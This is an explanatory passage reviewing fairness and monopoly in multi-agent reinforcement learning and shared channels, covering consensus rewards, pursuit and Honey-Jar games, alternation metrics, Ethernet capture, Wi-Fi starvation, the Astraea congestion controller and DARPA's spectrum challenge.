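Agents can calculate a shared reward without a central unit by averaging their local rewards with their neighbours', much as in Jiang and Lu's gossip algorithm. *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (Oh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method, called average consensus, to four devices that listen before they transmit. Each device calculates a local reward, exchanges it with its neighbours in three rounds, and uses the result to update its own policy.

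Suppose four devices form a ring, and each replaces its reward with the average of its own and its two neighbours' rewards. One device has waited a long time and has a reward of −4, while the others have 0.

| Round | Waiting device | Its two neighbours | Device opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.33 | −1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| 3 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −0.89 |

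The true average is −1, so after three rounds every device's value is within about 11 per cent of it. Helping the waiting device now improves the reward of the other three, although the reward alone doesn't show which device is waiting.

Oh and colleagues compared this method with a version in which a central unit trained on data from all the devices, and with methods that don't learn. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest device throughput, divided by the highest.

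| Method | Total throughput (Mbps) | Throughput gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed transmission probability of 1/4 | 39.8 | 0.64 |
| Random waiting times from a fixed range | 50.0 | 0.59 |
| Central training | 58.1 | 0.139 |
| Consensus | 57.7 | 0.142 |

Consensus performed about as well as central training on average over 20 runs, and it converged sooner. According to Oh and colleagues, the central learner was slower because it had to process all devices' combined data. Packets arrived faster than the channel could carry them, so low demand alone does not explain the small gap between the two methods.

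The local reward is minus a weighted sum of the time since the device's last success and the length of its queue. The waiting term is closely related to alpha-fairness. A device that succeeds once every g slots has waited about g/2 slots on average. Its throughput x is 1/g successes per slot, so its average waiting penalty is about 1/(2x). Summed over all devices and counted as a negative reward, this is half the alpha-fair score for α = 2, which favours starved devices more strongly than proportional fairness does. Irregular turns increase the average wait, so the reward also favours short, regular turns over long ones.

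The devices can also hear which device each acknowledgement is for, so each knows how long all the others have been waiting. They could take turns by each transmitting when its wait is the longest. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this cue from that of the reward. Oh and colleagues prove that learning converges, but only to somewhere near a point where small policy changes no longer help, and such a point need not be fair. Four devices need few extra messages, but these require links between neighbours.

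Averaging works for any reward that is a sum with one term per agent, including the total-throughput reward. If the devices averaged their successes instead of their waiting times, each would receive the network's throughput divided by the number of devices. They would be just as cooperative and exchange just as many messages, but a monopoly would give them the same reward as taking turns.

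## Do the same patterns appear in other shared-resource games?

One agent often ends up with every success on a slotted channel, even when the whole team shares the reward. Three features of the channel could contribute to this. Two agents that use it at once both fail, idling carries no penalty unless the designer adds one, and an idle agent usually can't see what the others are doing. Games outside communications change one or more of these features, so they help to show which matter.

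### A shared reward with one capturer

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, trained three pursuers to catch an evader on a two-dimensional plane. A capture gave a reward of 50, and each step without one gave a reward of −0.1. Under the individual reward, a pursuer received the 50 only if it made the capture itself. Under the shared reward, each pursuer received the sum of all three pursuers' rewards. Each pursuer saw the positions and headings of all the others and trained its own network. The task got steadily harder during training as the pursuers' speed fell from 1.2 to 0.4 times the evader's.

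The shared reward produced much better pursuers. They kept catching the evader even when they moved at half its speed, whereas success under the individual reward dropped off once the pursuers were no longer faster than the evader. But the shared reward did not spread the captures among the pursuers. In tests at equal speed, with 100 chases for each of five training runs, one pursuer made most of the captures while the other two herded the evader towards it. The design did not determine which pursuer took this role.

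This agrees with the channel results for the total-throughput reward. All three pursuers get the same reward for a capture, whoever makes it, so the reward gives them no reason to take turns. Unlike agents on a channel, pursuers don't block one another, and several can make a capture together. Delay hurts the whole team, so the helpers have to do necessary work rather than stay out of the way as silent agents do on a channel. Their low share of captures is a milder inequality than starvation.

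Teams can also contain agents that do nothing. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) replaced each trained agent's information about itself in a cooperative cooking game and measured how far the team's reward fell. In one team, an agent never moved during the run, and disrupting it made no difference to the reward.

With the individual reward, a single pursuer also ended up making all the captures when the pursuers' speed was between 0.6 and 0.9 times the evader's. As captures became harder, the other pursuers stopped receiving the reward from which they had learned to chase, and they gradually lost the ability. Their lack of success was enough to keep them out, whereas on a channel a monopolist actively prevents the others from succeeding.

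### The cost of making agents alike

Grupen and colleagues then tried two ways of making the captures more equal. The first, Fair-E, gives all pursuers the same network weights. They prove that this gives identical pursuers equal chances of making a capture, provided each is equally likely to start in any position. The captures became nearly even, but the success rate fell steeply once the pursuers' speed was below 0.9.

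The second method, Fair-ER, keeps separate networks and penalises a pursuer for choosing a different heading from its teammates in the same situation. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fairness had little or no effect on the success rate at speeds of 0.8 and above, but at lower speeds, larger values of λ quickly reduced it. At λ = 1, the team did worse than with Fair-E.

Grupen and colleagues conclude that fairness reduces performance little when agents are skilled and a lot when they are not. However, their penalty targets differences in behaviour, not unequal captures. Slow pursuers have to approach from different sides, and so on different headings, but they could still swap roles between chases. The experiment therefore measures how much performance is lost by making the agents act alike, and rotating the roles might reduce performance less.

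The proof also concerns each agent's chances before a chase begins. Naparstek and Cohen's users had identical weights as well, yet most of their runs under the total-throughput reward ended in monopoly. Each user was equally likely to become a monopolist, but the roles stayed fixed once a run was under way. Unlike a continuous run on a channel, the pursuit game restarts from new positions with every chase, so a different pursuer can make the next capture.

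### One prize per round

In the Battle of the Exes, two players each choose between two places, one better than the other. If they choose differently, the player at the better place gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they choose the same place, both get nothing. The fair and efficient solution is to take turns at the better place. In experiments by Hawkins and Goldstone, some pairs of people came close to perfect alternation, and turn-taking was much more common when players could watch each other move before committing to a choice.

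Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, study the Honey-Jar Game, a related game for up to ten agents. In each episode, the agents race towards a single prize, each choosing at every step to move or stay. An agent that arrives alone receives 100. If several but not all of the n agents arrive together, each receives 100/n. If all arrive together, none receives anything. Agents can see one another's positions, and there is no penalty for waiting beyond the missed chance.

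With two agents, the payoffs match those of the slotted channel with an own-success reward and no collision penalty. With more agents, the prize is only partly exclusive because most ties still earn some reward.

### Why equal averages can hide the absence of turns

Earlier studies of such games often compared the lowest number of wins with the highest. Papadopoulos and colleagues define this ratio only over agents with at least one win, because otherwise a single excluded agent would reduce it to zero. But then a group in which three of ten agents never win can still get a perfect score of 1, if the other seven win equally often. Jain's index would be 0.7 in that case, but neither measure depends on the order of the wins.

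Their reference pattern is perfect alternation, in which every agent wins exactly once in any n consecutive episodes. They propose six measures of how close a sequence comes to it. Each one scores every window of n episodes and averages the scores. Two of them work as follows:

- EALT multiplies the number of episodes with a single winner by the number of different agents that reached the prize, and divides by n².
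- AALT counts the agents with exactly one solo win and divides by the total number of arrivals.

The table applies both to two agents over 100 episodes, with one winner per episode.

| Order of wins | Jain's index | EALT | AALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B alternate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, B, B, A, repeated | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| A coin toss picks each winner | about 0.99 | about 0.75 | about 0.50 |
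| A wins 50 times, then B wins 50 times | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| A always wins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Jain's index barely distinguishes the first four rows. On the alternation measures, two long blocks score almost the same as a monopoly, because one agent has a monopoly within nearly every short window. The coin toss shows that agents can reach a respectable-looking EALT of 0.75 without learning anything about taking turns, so scores also need to be compared with chance. The alternation measures also can't distinguish the regular pattern in the second row from luck.

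Papadopoulos (2020), in *Study of Turn-Taking Coordination for n-agents*, had already concluded from 43 experiments that an outcome can be fair and efficient on the usual measures and still fall short of perfect alternation.

### Q-learners that do worse than chance

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained independent Q-learners in groups of 2 to 10. Some saw only the agents' positions, and others also saw who had won the previous episode. The ratio of lowest to highest total reward often exceeded 0.9. Yet on all six alternation measures, the learners scored below agents that moved at random. The table shows how far their EALT was from the random level.

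| What the agents see | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only | −20% | – | −92% |
| Positions and previous winner | – | −76% | −10% |

Missing memory can't fully explain this. Agents that know the previous winner could rotate perfectly if each moved only after a particular other agent had won, but the learners didn't find this rule. A deep Q-network did no better than the simple learner in the one setting where Papadopoulos and colleagues tried it, with three agents that saw only positions.

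The scores for that setting also rule out a lasting monopoly. The simple learners had an EALT of 0.20, against 0.55 for random play. If one agent had always won alone, the EALT would have been 0.33. A value of 0.20 is possible only if at least 40 per cent of episodes had no single winner, so the agents must often have arrived together.

This happens because, within an episode, the reward for moving is never lower than the reward for staying. Suppose nine of ten agents rush for the prize every time and the tenth stays away. Each of the nine receives 10 per episode, the same as the average under perfect rotation. None of them gains by holding back, and the tenth gains nothing by joining, because then everyone gets zero. The group collects 90 per cent of the possible reward, and the reward ratio is a perfect 1 because it leaves out the excluded agent. But no agent ever wins alone, so EALT is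 0.

Game theory predicts this kind of crowding on a channel without a collision penalty, whereas a penalty favours monopoly. The Honey-Jar results are therefore consistent with the channel results, given the difference in collision penalties. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried splitting the prize evenly among all who arrived, and the learners still did worse than random play at every group size.

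### When changing hands costs a turn

Long turns can be a better way to share than perfect alternation. Kumar and Yeoh include a game in which four agents compete for one job over 100 steps. The agent that holds the job earns 1 per step. To let another take over, it must give up the job and earn nothing for that step. If one agent keeps the job throughout, the total is 100. Simple turn-taking brings only 50, because every second step is spent on a handover. The best fair solution has few handovers and gives each agent 24, for a total of 96. Yet its long turns would score little better than monopoly on an alternation measure. On a slotted channel with a common clock, a handover wastes no slots. But Zhao and Dai's bandits need several slots of competition to choose each new holder, so shorter waits mean lower throughput there too.

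Kumar and Yeoh's framework, GIFF, does not retrain the agents. A central arbitrator takes the value that each agent has learned for each action and adjusts it before allocating the resource:

adjusted value = (1 − β) × learned value + β × (fairness gain + δ × correction)

The fairness gain is how much a fairness score would change if the agent received the value of that action and everyone else's total stayed the same. The correction compares this gain with the average gain if other agents received the resource instead, then multiplies the difference by how much better the action is than the agent's worst option. β is the weight on fairness, and δ is the weight on the correction.

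For example, suppose the fairness score is the sum of the logarithms, A has earned 10 so far, B has earned 2, and the job is worth 1.

| | A takes the job | B takes the job |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness gain | ln(11/10) = 0.10 | ln(3/2) = 0.41 |
| Correction | −0.31 | +0.31 |

A's own fairness gain is positive, so with δ = 0, A would keep the job even at β = 1, where only fairness counts. With δ above about 0.31, A's adjusted value at β = 1 is negative, and A does better to leave. The obstacle at δ = 0 also appears on the channel when an agent's reward contains only its own logarithmic term.

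In the job game, GIFF came close to the total of 96 with an alpha-fair score and δ of about 0.1. Kumar and Yeoh found this setting by trying many combinations of β and δ. With a different score that gives the most weight to the worst-off agents, large β and δ brought back wasteful turn-taking.

They also tested GIFF on two allocation problems based on real data:

- In ridesharing, the arbitrator assigned morning passengers in Manhattan to 1,000 simulated vehicles. GIFF gave a better balance between service and equality among drivers than an earlier method designed for ridesharing. At high fairness weights, one version of that method made drivers' trip numbers less equal than no adjustment at all.
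- In homelessness services, the arbitrator assigned 13,940 households to four kinds of help, using estimates of each household's risk of becoming homeless again. Kumar and Yeoh grouped the households by 38 different characteristics, one at a time. For 90 per cent of these groupings, GIFF achieved a 60 per cent improvement in the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

In all three settings, two agents can't receive the same resource, and an agent that goes without it loses the benefit. But the arbitrator knows every agent's past total and can move a resource from one agent to another in a single decision. These results show what an agent would need to take into account to yield, but not that independent learners would discover it.

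### Searching trained teams for unfair episodes

A team that shares well on average can still treat one member badly in some situations. *FairTest* looks for such situations in trained teams. It starts from ordinary episodes, then changes the agents' positions and speeds partway through or recombines parts of different episodes. A separate model predicts which episodes are likely to be unfair, and the search concentrates on those and on episodes in which the agents' choices were nearly tied.

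The study covers three tasks, each with three agents: spreading out to cover three landmarks, gathering food, and chasing a prey. An episode counts as a failure if Jain's index is at or below 0.80 for landmarks and pursuit, or 0.67 for food gathering. An index of 0.80 corresponds, for example, to one agent receiving about a fifth as much as each of the others. The index is 0.67 when two agents share everything equally and the third gets nothing.

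The table gives the average number of failures over ten test runs, first for random testing and then for *FairTest*.

| Task | Agents trained independently | Agents trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 84 and 1,127 | 96 and 1,055 |
| Food gathering | 4,702 and 20,592 | 4,707 and 19,403 |
| Pursuit | 883 and 4,523 | 433 and 1,931 |

*FairTest* found more failures than random testing and three other search methods in every case. Most of the improvement in the pursuit task came from ranking the candidates. Without that step, the search found 1,046 failures for independent agents instead of 4,523.

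These counts are not failure rates, because the search is designed to visit unfair situations. The food-gathering counts also exceed the stated budget of 18,000 episodes per run, so they must include more than one result per episode. The thresholds differ too, and were chosen to make failures clear but not too common. Random testing better shows how training affects fairness. In those tests, independent and joint training produced almost the same number of failures in the first two tasks and differed clearly only in pursuit.

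The counts also don't show whether the same agent loses each time. An episode in which one agent finds no food counts as a failure, whether the same agent or a different one goes hungry in the next. To detect starvation, a tester would have to follow each agent across episodes.

The resources are also less exclusive than a channel. One agent can be close to the prey without keeping another away, and there are as many landmarks as agents. Food disappears once agents collect it, but several can collect it together. In the pursuit task, each agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from the prey, so idling lowers its reward. A low index there usually means that one predator has fallen behind, not that another has taken its share.

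### Which features matter?

Agents that can see each other don't necessarily take turns. The pursuers and the Honey-Jar agents could see every position, but they still settled into fixed roles or crowded the prize. People in the Battle of the Exes used what they saw to alternate, so the information was useful. The learners, however, got no reward for using it that way.

Exclusivity and the penalty for a failed attempt have a clearer effect. Agents that fall behind stop trying when failed attempts are penalized, as on a channel with a collision penalty, but keep trying and interfere with one another when they are not. A penalty for idling discourages agents from giving up, as the waiting penalty did in *KISS*, but only if it falls on the idle agent. In the pursuit game, the penalty for delay falls on the whole team, and the team kept it lowest by letting one agent make the captures.

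## What real networks and contests show

A device can take over a shared channel even when it has no reward to pursue. Engineers ran into this problem in the early 1990s on Ethernet, which then connected office computers through a shared cable. They called it the capture effect.

### How Ethernet stations captured the cable

An Ethernet station waited until the cable was silent and then sent a packet. If two stations started together, both detected the collision, stopped, and waited a random number of 51.2-microsecond slots. After a packet's first collision, a station waited either 0 or 1 slots. Each further collision doubled the number of possible waits, up to a range of 0 to 1,023 slots.

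A successful transmission reset the sender's collision count to zero but left every other station's count unchanged. Hayes and Molle (1995), in *Solving Capture in Switched Two-Node Ethernets by Changing Only One Node*, call this the most important point in explaining capture.

Suppose stations A and B both have long queues. They collide, A draws a wait of 0 and B a wait of 1, and A sends its packet. A then moves on to a new packet that hasn't collided yet, while B still has its old one. They collide again. A chooses between 0 and 1 as before, but B now chooses from 0 to 3. The table continues the trace, assuming A wins each round at the first attempt.

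| Packet A is sending | A's possible waits | B's possible waits | A goes first | B goes first | They collide again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Second | 0–1 | 0–3 | 5/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Third | 0–1 | 0–7 | 13/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Fourth | 0–1 | 0–15 | 29/32 | 1/32 | 1/16 |

A's advantage thus grows from 5:1 to 13:1 and then to 29:1. A patent application by the computer maker Digital Equipment, *Backoff time evaluation method for ethernet* (Yang, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 1995), traces the same steps. It puts the largest possible advantage at 1,021:1, but its own steps lead to 2,045:1.

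A station discards a packet after 16 failed attempts. If both queues stay full, then after its first success A has a calculated chance of roughly 70 per cent of keeping B out until B discards its packet.

In practice a station's queue runs empty, which lets the other station in. Hayes and Molle simulated two stations with packets arriving at random. When the 10-megabit network carried 9 megabits per second, a station sent 214 packets in a row on average before the other got one through. The other station's first packet waited about 47 milliseconds at the front of its queue. That station then started a long run of its own, so the sharing was unfair over short periods but equal over long ones.

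With Zhao and Dai's bandits, the first success also determines which agent holds the channel, but through the agents' estimates of the value of transmitting. An Ethernet station only adjusts its waiting time, so adaptation can favour the last winner even without such estimates. In both cases, capture keeps total throughput high because few packets collide.

Hayes and Molle relied on simulation because they couldn't build modified hardware, but their simulator reproduced well-known measurements from a real Ethernet. Capture also appeared when they fed it packet traces from a student computing facility. The earlier measurements didn't show capture because they included only the mean delay, which averaged one very long wait with hundreds of waits close to zero.

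Ramakrishnan and Yang (1994) measured a performance loss caused by capture under TCP/IP, the standard Internet protocols. Yang and colleagues explain that the receiver must send its acknowledgements over the same cable, where the capturing sender blocks them.

In one version of their remedy, a station that has captured the cable waits exactly two slots after its next collision. If B is choosing a wait of 0 to 3 slots, it then goes first half the time instead of one time in eight. In *TCP Local Area Normal behaviour*, a mailing-list message, Ramakrishnan (2005) recalls that Digital built the solution into its later Ethernet chips. Full-duplex Ethernet, in which both ends of a link can send at once, has since made capture less relevant on cables, but Ramakrishnan considered capture still relevant to wireless networks.

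### Starvation by position in Wi-Fi

Either Ethernet station could win, but in some wireless layouts the loser is known in advance. Suppose three links are in a row, and the middle link interferes with both outer links, which are too far apart to hear each other. An outer link can send whenever the middle one is silent, but the middle link has to wait until both outer links are silent at the same time.

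A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a link that hears silence waits 1 unit of time on average and then sends for 10 units on average, without collisions. In the long run, the network moves between any two neighbouring states equally often in each direction. The relative time spent in each state is therefore 1 for silence, 10 for each link sending alone, and 100 for both outer links sending together, which adds up to 131. The middle link sends 10/131 of the time, or 8 per cent, and each outer link 110/131, or 84 per cent. If transmissions last 100 units instead, the middle link sends 1 per cent of the time and each outer link 98 per cent.

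All three links in this model follow the same rule, and none of them learns. The reward for a learner in this layout also involves a choice that doesn't arise when all agents interfere with each other, because sharing here reduces total throughput.

| Objective | Each outer link | Middle link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total throughput | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Highest sum of logarithms | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
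| Equal shares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

A total-throughput reward thus favours starvation of the middle link outright, whereas on a single slotted channel it is indifferent between monopoly and turn-taking.

Moon, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-DCF*, simulated this layout with the standard Wi-Fi access rules, and the middle link's throughput fell almost to zero. Their learned protocol, NeuroDCF, restored its share. Each sender measures its own throughput, delay, errors and queue, and how busy the channel appears, then chooses how long to wait before transmitting and how fast to release packets from its queue. All senders share one reward, which is the sum of the logarithms of their recent throughputs minus a small penalty for long queues. A central unit trains one neural network for all the senders, and each sender then uses its own copy without exchanging messages.

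O-DCF, a hand-designed protocol in which a sender becomes more aggressive as its queue grows, also reached the best allocation, so learning was not necessary to correct the shares. NeuroDCF's main advantage was that it shortened queues by up to 83.5 per cent, because a sender no longer needed a large backlog before it could claim the channel. Moon and colleagues also report a gain of up to 204.4 per cent in total utility over standard Wi-Fi, but that percentage is hard to interpret because the utility is a sum of logarithms, whose value depends on the unit of throughput.

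The simulations used an established network simulator but assumed that signals never fade and that two links interfere either completely or not at all. Real interference changes as people and devices move. One version of NeuroDCF, trained on random layouts of ten links, worked in layouts it had not seen, though its queues were usually somewhat longer than those of versions trained on a single layout.

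Repeated runs can show whether unfairness comes from the layout or from chance and learning. If the link in the same position loses every time, the layout is responsible, as it probably was for the starved middle access point in the earlier Wi-Fi simulations. Chance and learning are responsible when identical agents in equivalent positions lose about equally often.

### Astraea and flows that start at different times

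When data flows share an Internet link, excess packets wait in a queue instead of colliding, so a new flow can usually get some data through. But an established flow can still keep most of the capacity.

Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, tested Aurora, the older learned controller, on an 80-megabit link and found that it left no bandwidth for other flows. Aurora's reward depends only on its own flow's throughput, delay and losses.

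They designed a new controller, Astraea, and trained it with two to five flows on one link. The flows started at random times and ran for random periods. All of them used the same neural network and received the same reward, which combines throughput, delay, losses, steadiness and a fairness penalty. The penalty is

standard deviation of the flows' recent throughputs / their total throughput

Liao and colleagues rejected Jain's index for this purpose because it barely changes when the flows are nearly equal. When two flows go from 50 and 50 megabits per second to 60 and 40, the index falls by only 0.04. The penalty rises by 0.10 under the formula above, although Liao and colleagues give a change of 0.19.

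The fairness penalty has a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.1 for throughput. For two flows, a complete monopoly lowers the reward by 0.01, as much as leaving a tenth of the link unused. Such a small weight can be enough to favor equal sharing here because the throughput part of the reward is the same for monopoly and equal sharing.

In the main test, three flows started 40 seconds apart on an emulated 100-megabit link. Over ten repetitions, Jain's index averaged 0.991. The table compares how quickly flows came within 10 per cent of their fair share after another flow arrived or left, and how much a new flow's throughput varied afterwards. Vivace and Orca are two other learning controllers.

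| Controller | Time to reach the fair share | Standard deviation of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Astraea | 0.41 seconds | 2.1 Mbps |
| Orca | 1.50 seconds | 5.5 Mbps |
| Vivace | 3.44 seconds | 6.0 Mbps |

The index also stayed above 0.95 in tests with two to eight flows over a wide range of link speeds and delays. Fairness was lower on slow links with short delays. Liao and colleagues suspect a rounding error, since a flow can have only a whole number of packets in transit. Such details are easy to miss in a simplified simulation. Astraea ran as software in Linux and sent actual packets over an emulated link.

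Its learned policy explains how the shares become equal. A flow with a small share slows down at a higher queueing delay than a flow with a large share does. Both flows are in the same queue, so at a given delay the large one shrinks while the small one grows. In Ethernet capture, by contrast, the station that loses becomes less aggressive. Liao and colleagues also state the relation between share and delay the other way round in one passage, but only the direction described here would lead to equality.

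Liao and colleagues tested Astraea on real Internet paths by sending data from home connections to Amazon's data centres, one flow at a time, for 60 seconds. Between continents, Astraea averaged 732 megabits per second, compared with 459 for Vivace and 236 for Orca. These results show that training on emulated links carried over to real traffic. The tests did not measure fairness between Astraea flows, so the evidence for equal sharing comes only from emulation. Han (2025), which presents a rival controller, includes Astraea among the methods that fail to achieve efficient fairness across varied networks.

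It is also uncertain how severe the original problem was. When Mbrice and Liu re-created Aurora in 2026, the index for two flows with staggered starts never fell below 0.672 in 50 episodes. They compare this with a value below 0.5 that they attribute to Liao and colleagues, but the index cannot go below 0.5 for two flows.

Mbrice and Liu suggest that their version backed off more readily because they had trained it on links with random packet losses of up to 5 per cent. If so, the same reward formula can lead to near-monopoly or near-equality depending on the training conditions. But the two studies also used different links, simulators and trained networks, so this is only one possible explanation.

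Astraea's success can't be credited to its fairness penalty alone, because it also differed from Aurora in having a shared reward, several flows during training and more information about the network.

### A contest scored by the worst-served team

The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge tested whether radio networks designed by different teams could share spectrum. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it from 2016 to 2019. According to the seminar slides *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2018), the networks had to make their own rules for sharing.

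The third-placed team, Zylinium, described the contest in *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (Embedded Intelligence Research, 2020), its final report to the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Each match had five teams with ten radios each. The radios were real, but their signals travelled through cables and an emulator instead of over the air. Teams could also exchange performance reports and requests for spectrum over a separate low-speed connection.

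Each team earned points by delivering data streams at the required speed and delay. Every second, the scoring rule compared all five teams with a threshold:

- If any team was below the threshold, every team received the lowest team's points.
- If all teams were above it, each team received its own points.

Suppose the threshold is 50 and the teams earn 90, 70, 60, 55 and 30 points. All of them receive 30. If the leader gives up some spectrum, and its points fall to 80 while the weakest team's rise to 51, the leader receives 80. The leader therefore gains by helping the weakest team, but only until that team reaches the threshold. After that, the rule works like an own-success reward, and further equality earns the leader nothing.

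The final round weakened even this incentive, because the ranking depended on each team's place in a match instead of its points. A team could jam all the others and at worst cause a draw, but it could lose its place by holding back. Embedded Intelligence Research concluded that the final rewarded aggression even when it harmed other teams.

Teams responded to this incentive. In practice matches, Zylinium's engineers saw rivals using more than a fair share of the spectrum, and they added two aggressive modes to their own radios. The radios followed fixed rules:

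- When the weakest team rose above 75 per cent of the threshold, they took much more spectrum.
- If they still scored less than 80 per cent of what they expected, several of them transmitted at once on different frequencies, which raised their power and the interference to others.
- When the weakest team fell below 75 per cent, they stepped back down, one level every three seconds.

In one practice match, Zylinium's spectrum use jumped from 7 to 17 of the 20 megahertz available whenever the weakest team did well enough, and dropped back when that team fell behind. Another team behaved similarly but took longer to cut back. Later in the match, the weakest team stopped reporting its score and Zylinium's radios no longer took it into account, so a network could lose its protection by failing to send a message.

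Cooperation produced benefits. Embedded Intelligence Research found that its radios performed much better when they took other teams' spectrum requests into account. In another test, five copies of its network all passed the threshold without interfering with an existing user of the band.

DARPA (2018) reported that 15 teams competed in the second preliminary event of its Spectrum Collaboration Challenge. According to Space Daily's *DARPA awards 6 teams during final Spectrum Collaboration Challenge Qualifier*, each team's radios played 105 matches, and programme manager Paul Tilghman said that autonomous collaboration had outperformed the status quo for the first time. RCR Wireless reported that in the deciding round of the final, each team first used a fixed allocation of 5 megahertz and then had to beat that result with the whole band open to everyone.

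These accounts show that networks of different designs could share spectrum productively, but not how equally they shared it. None gives the throughput shares needed to calculate Jain's index.

Zylinium's engineers designed most of its sharing behaviour, although the report's title includes the words "deep learning". They set the thresholds by hand, and standard optimisation software chose which data streams to serve and how to divide time slots among the team's own radios. The radios adjusted to measurements during a match, but the report describes no sharing policy that they learned from rewards. The engineers did most of the learning, by studying practice matches and changing the radios' rules in response to the scoring system. Other teams may have relied more on machine learning.

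### Has anyone studied independent learners in a deployed network?

None of these studies observed a deployed network in which each transmitter learned independently. Ethernet stations in everyday use adapted separately, but they followed a fixed rule and had no reward. NeuroDCF and Astraea learned from rewards, but they were trained jointly before use. Zylinium's radios shared real equipment with competitors, but they followed mostly hand-written rules and exchanged messages. Zhang and colleagues studied independent learners that exchanged no messages, but only in simulation.

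The designers of the two learned protocols chose not to use independent learning. Moon and colleagues argue that training each sender separately fails in complex settings because the other senders keep changing. Liao and colleagues warn that if each computer kept learning after deployment, the computers could end up with different controllers and share the network unpredictably. They recommend that a network administrator retrain one controller from time to time and distribute it to every computer.
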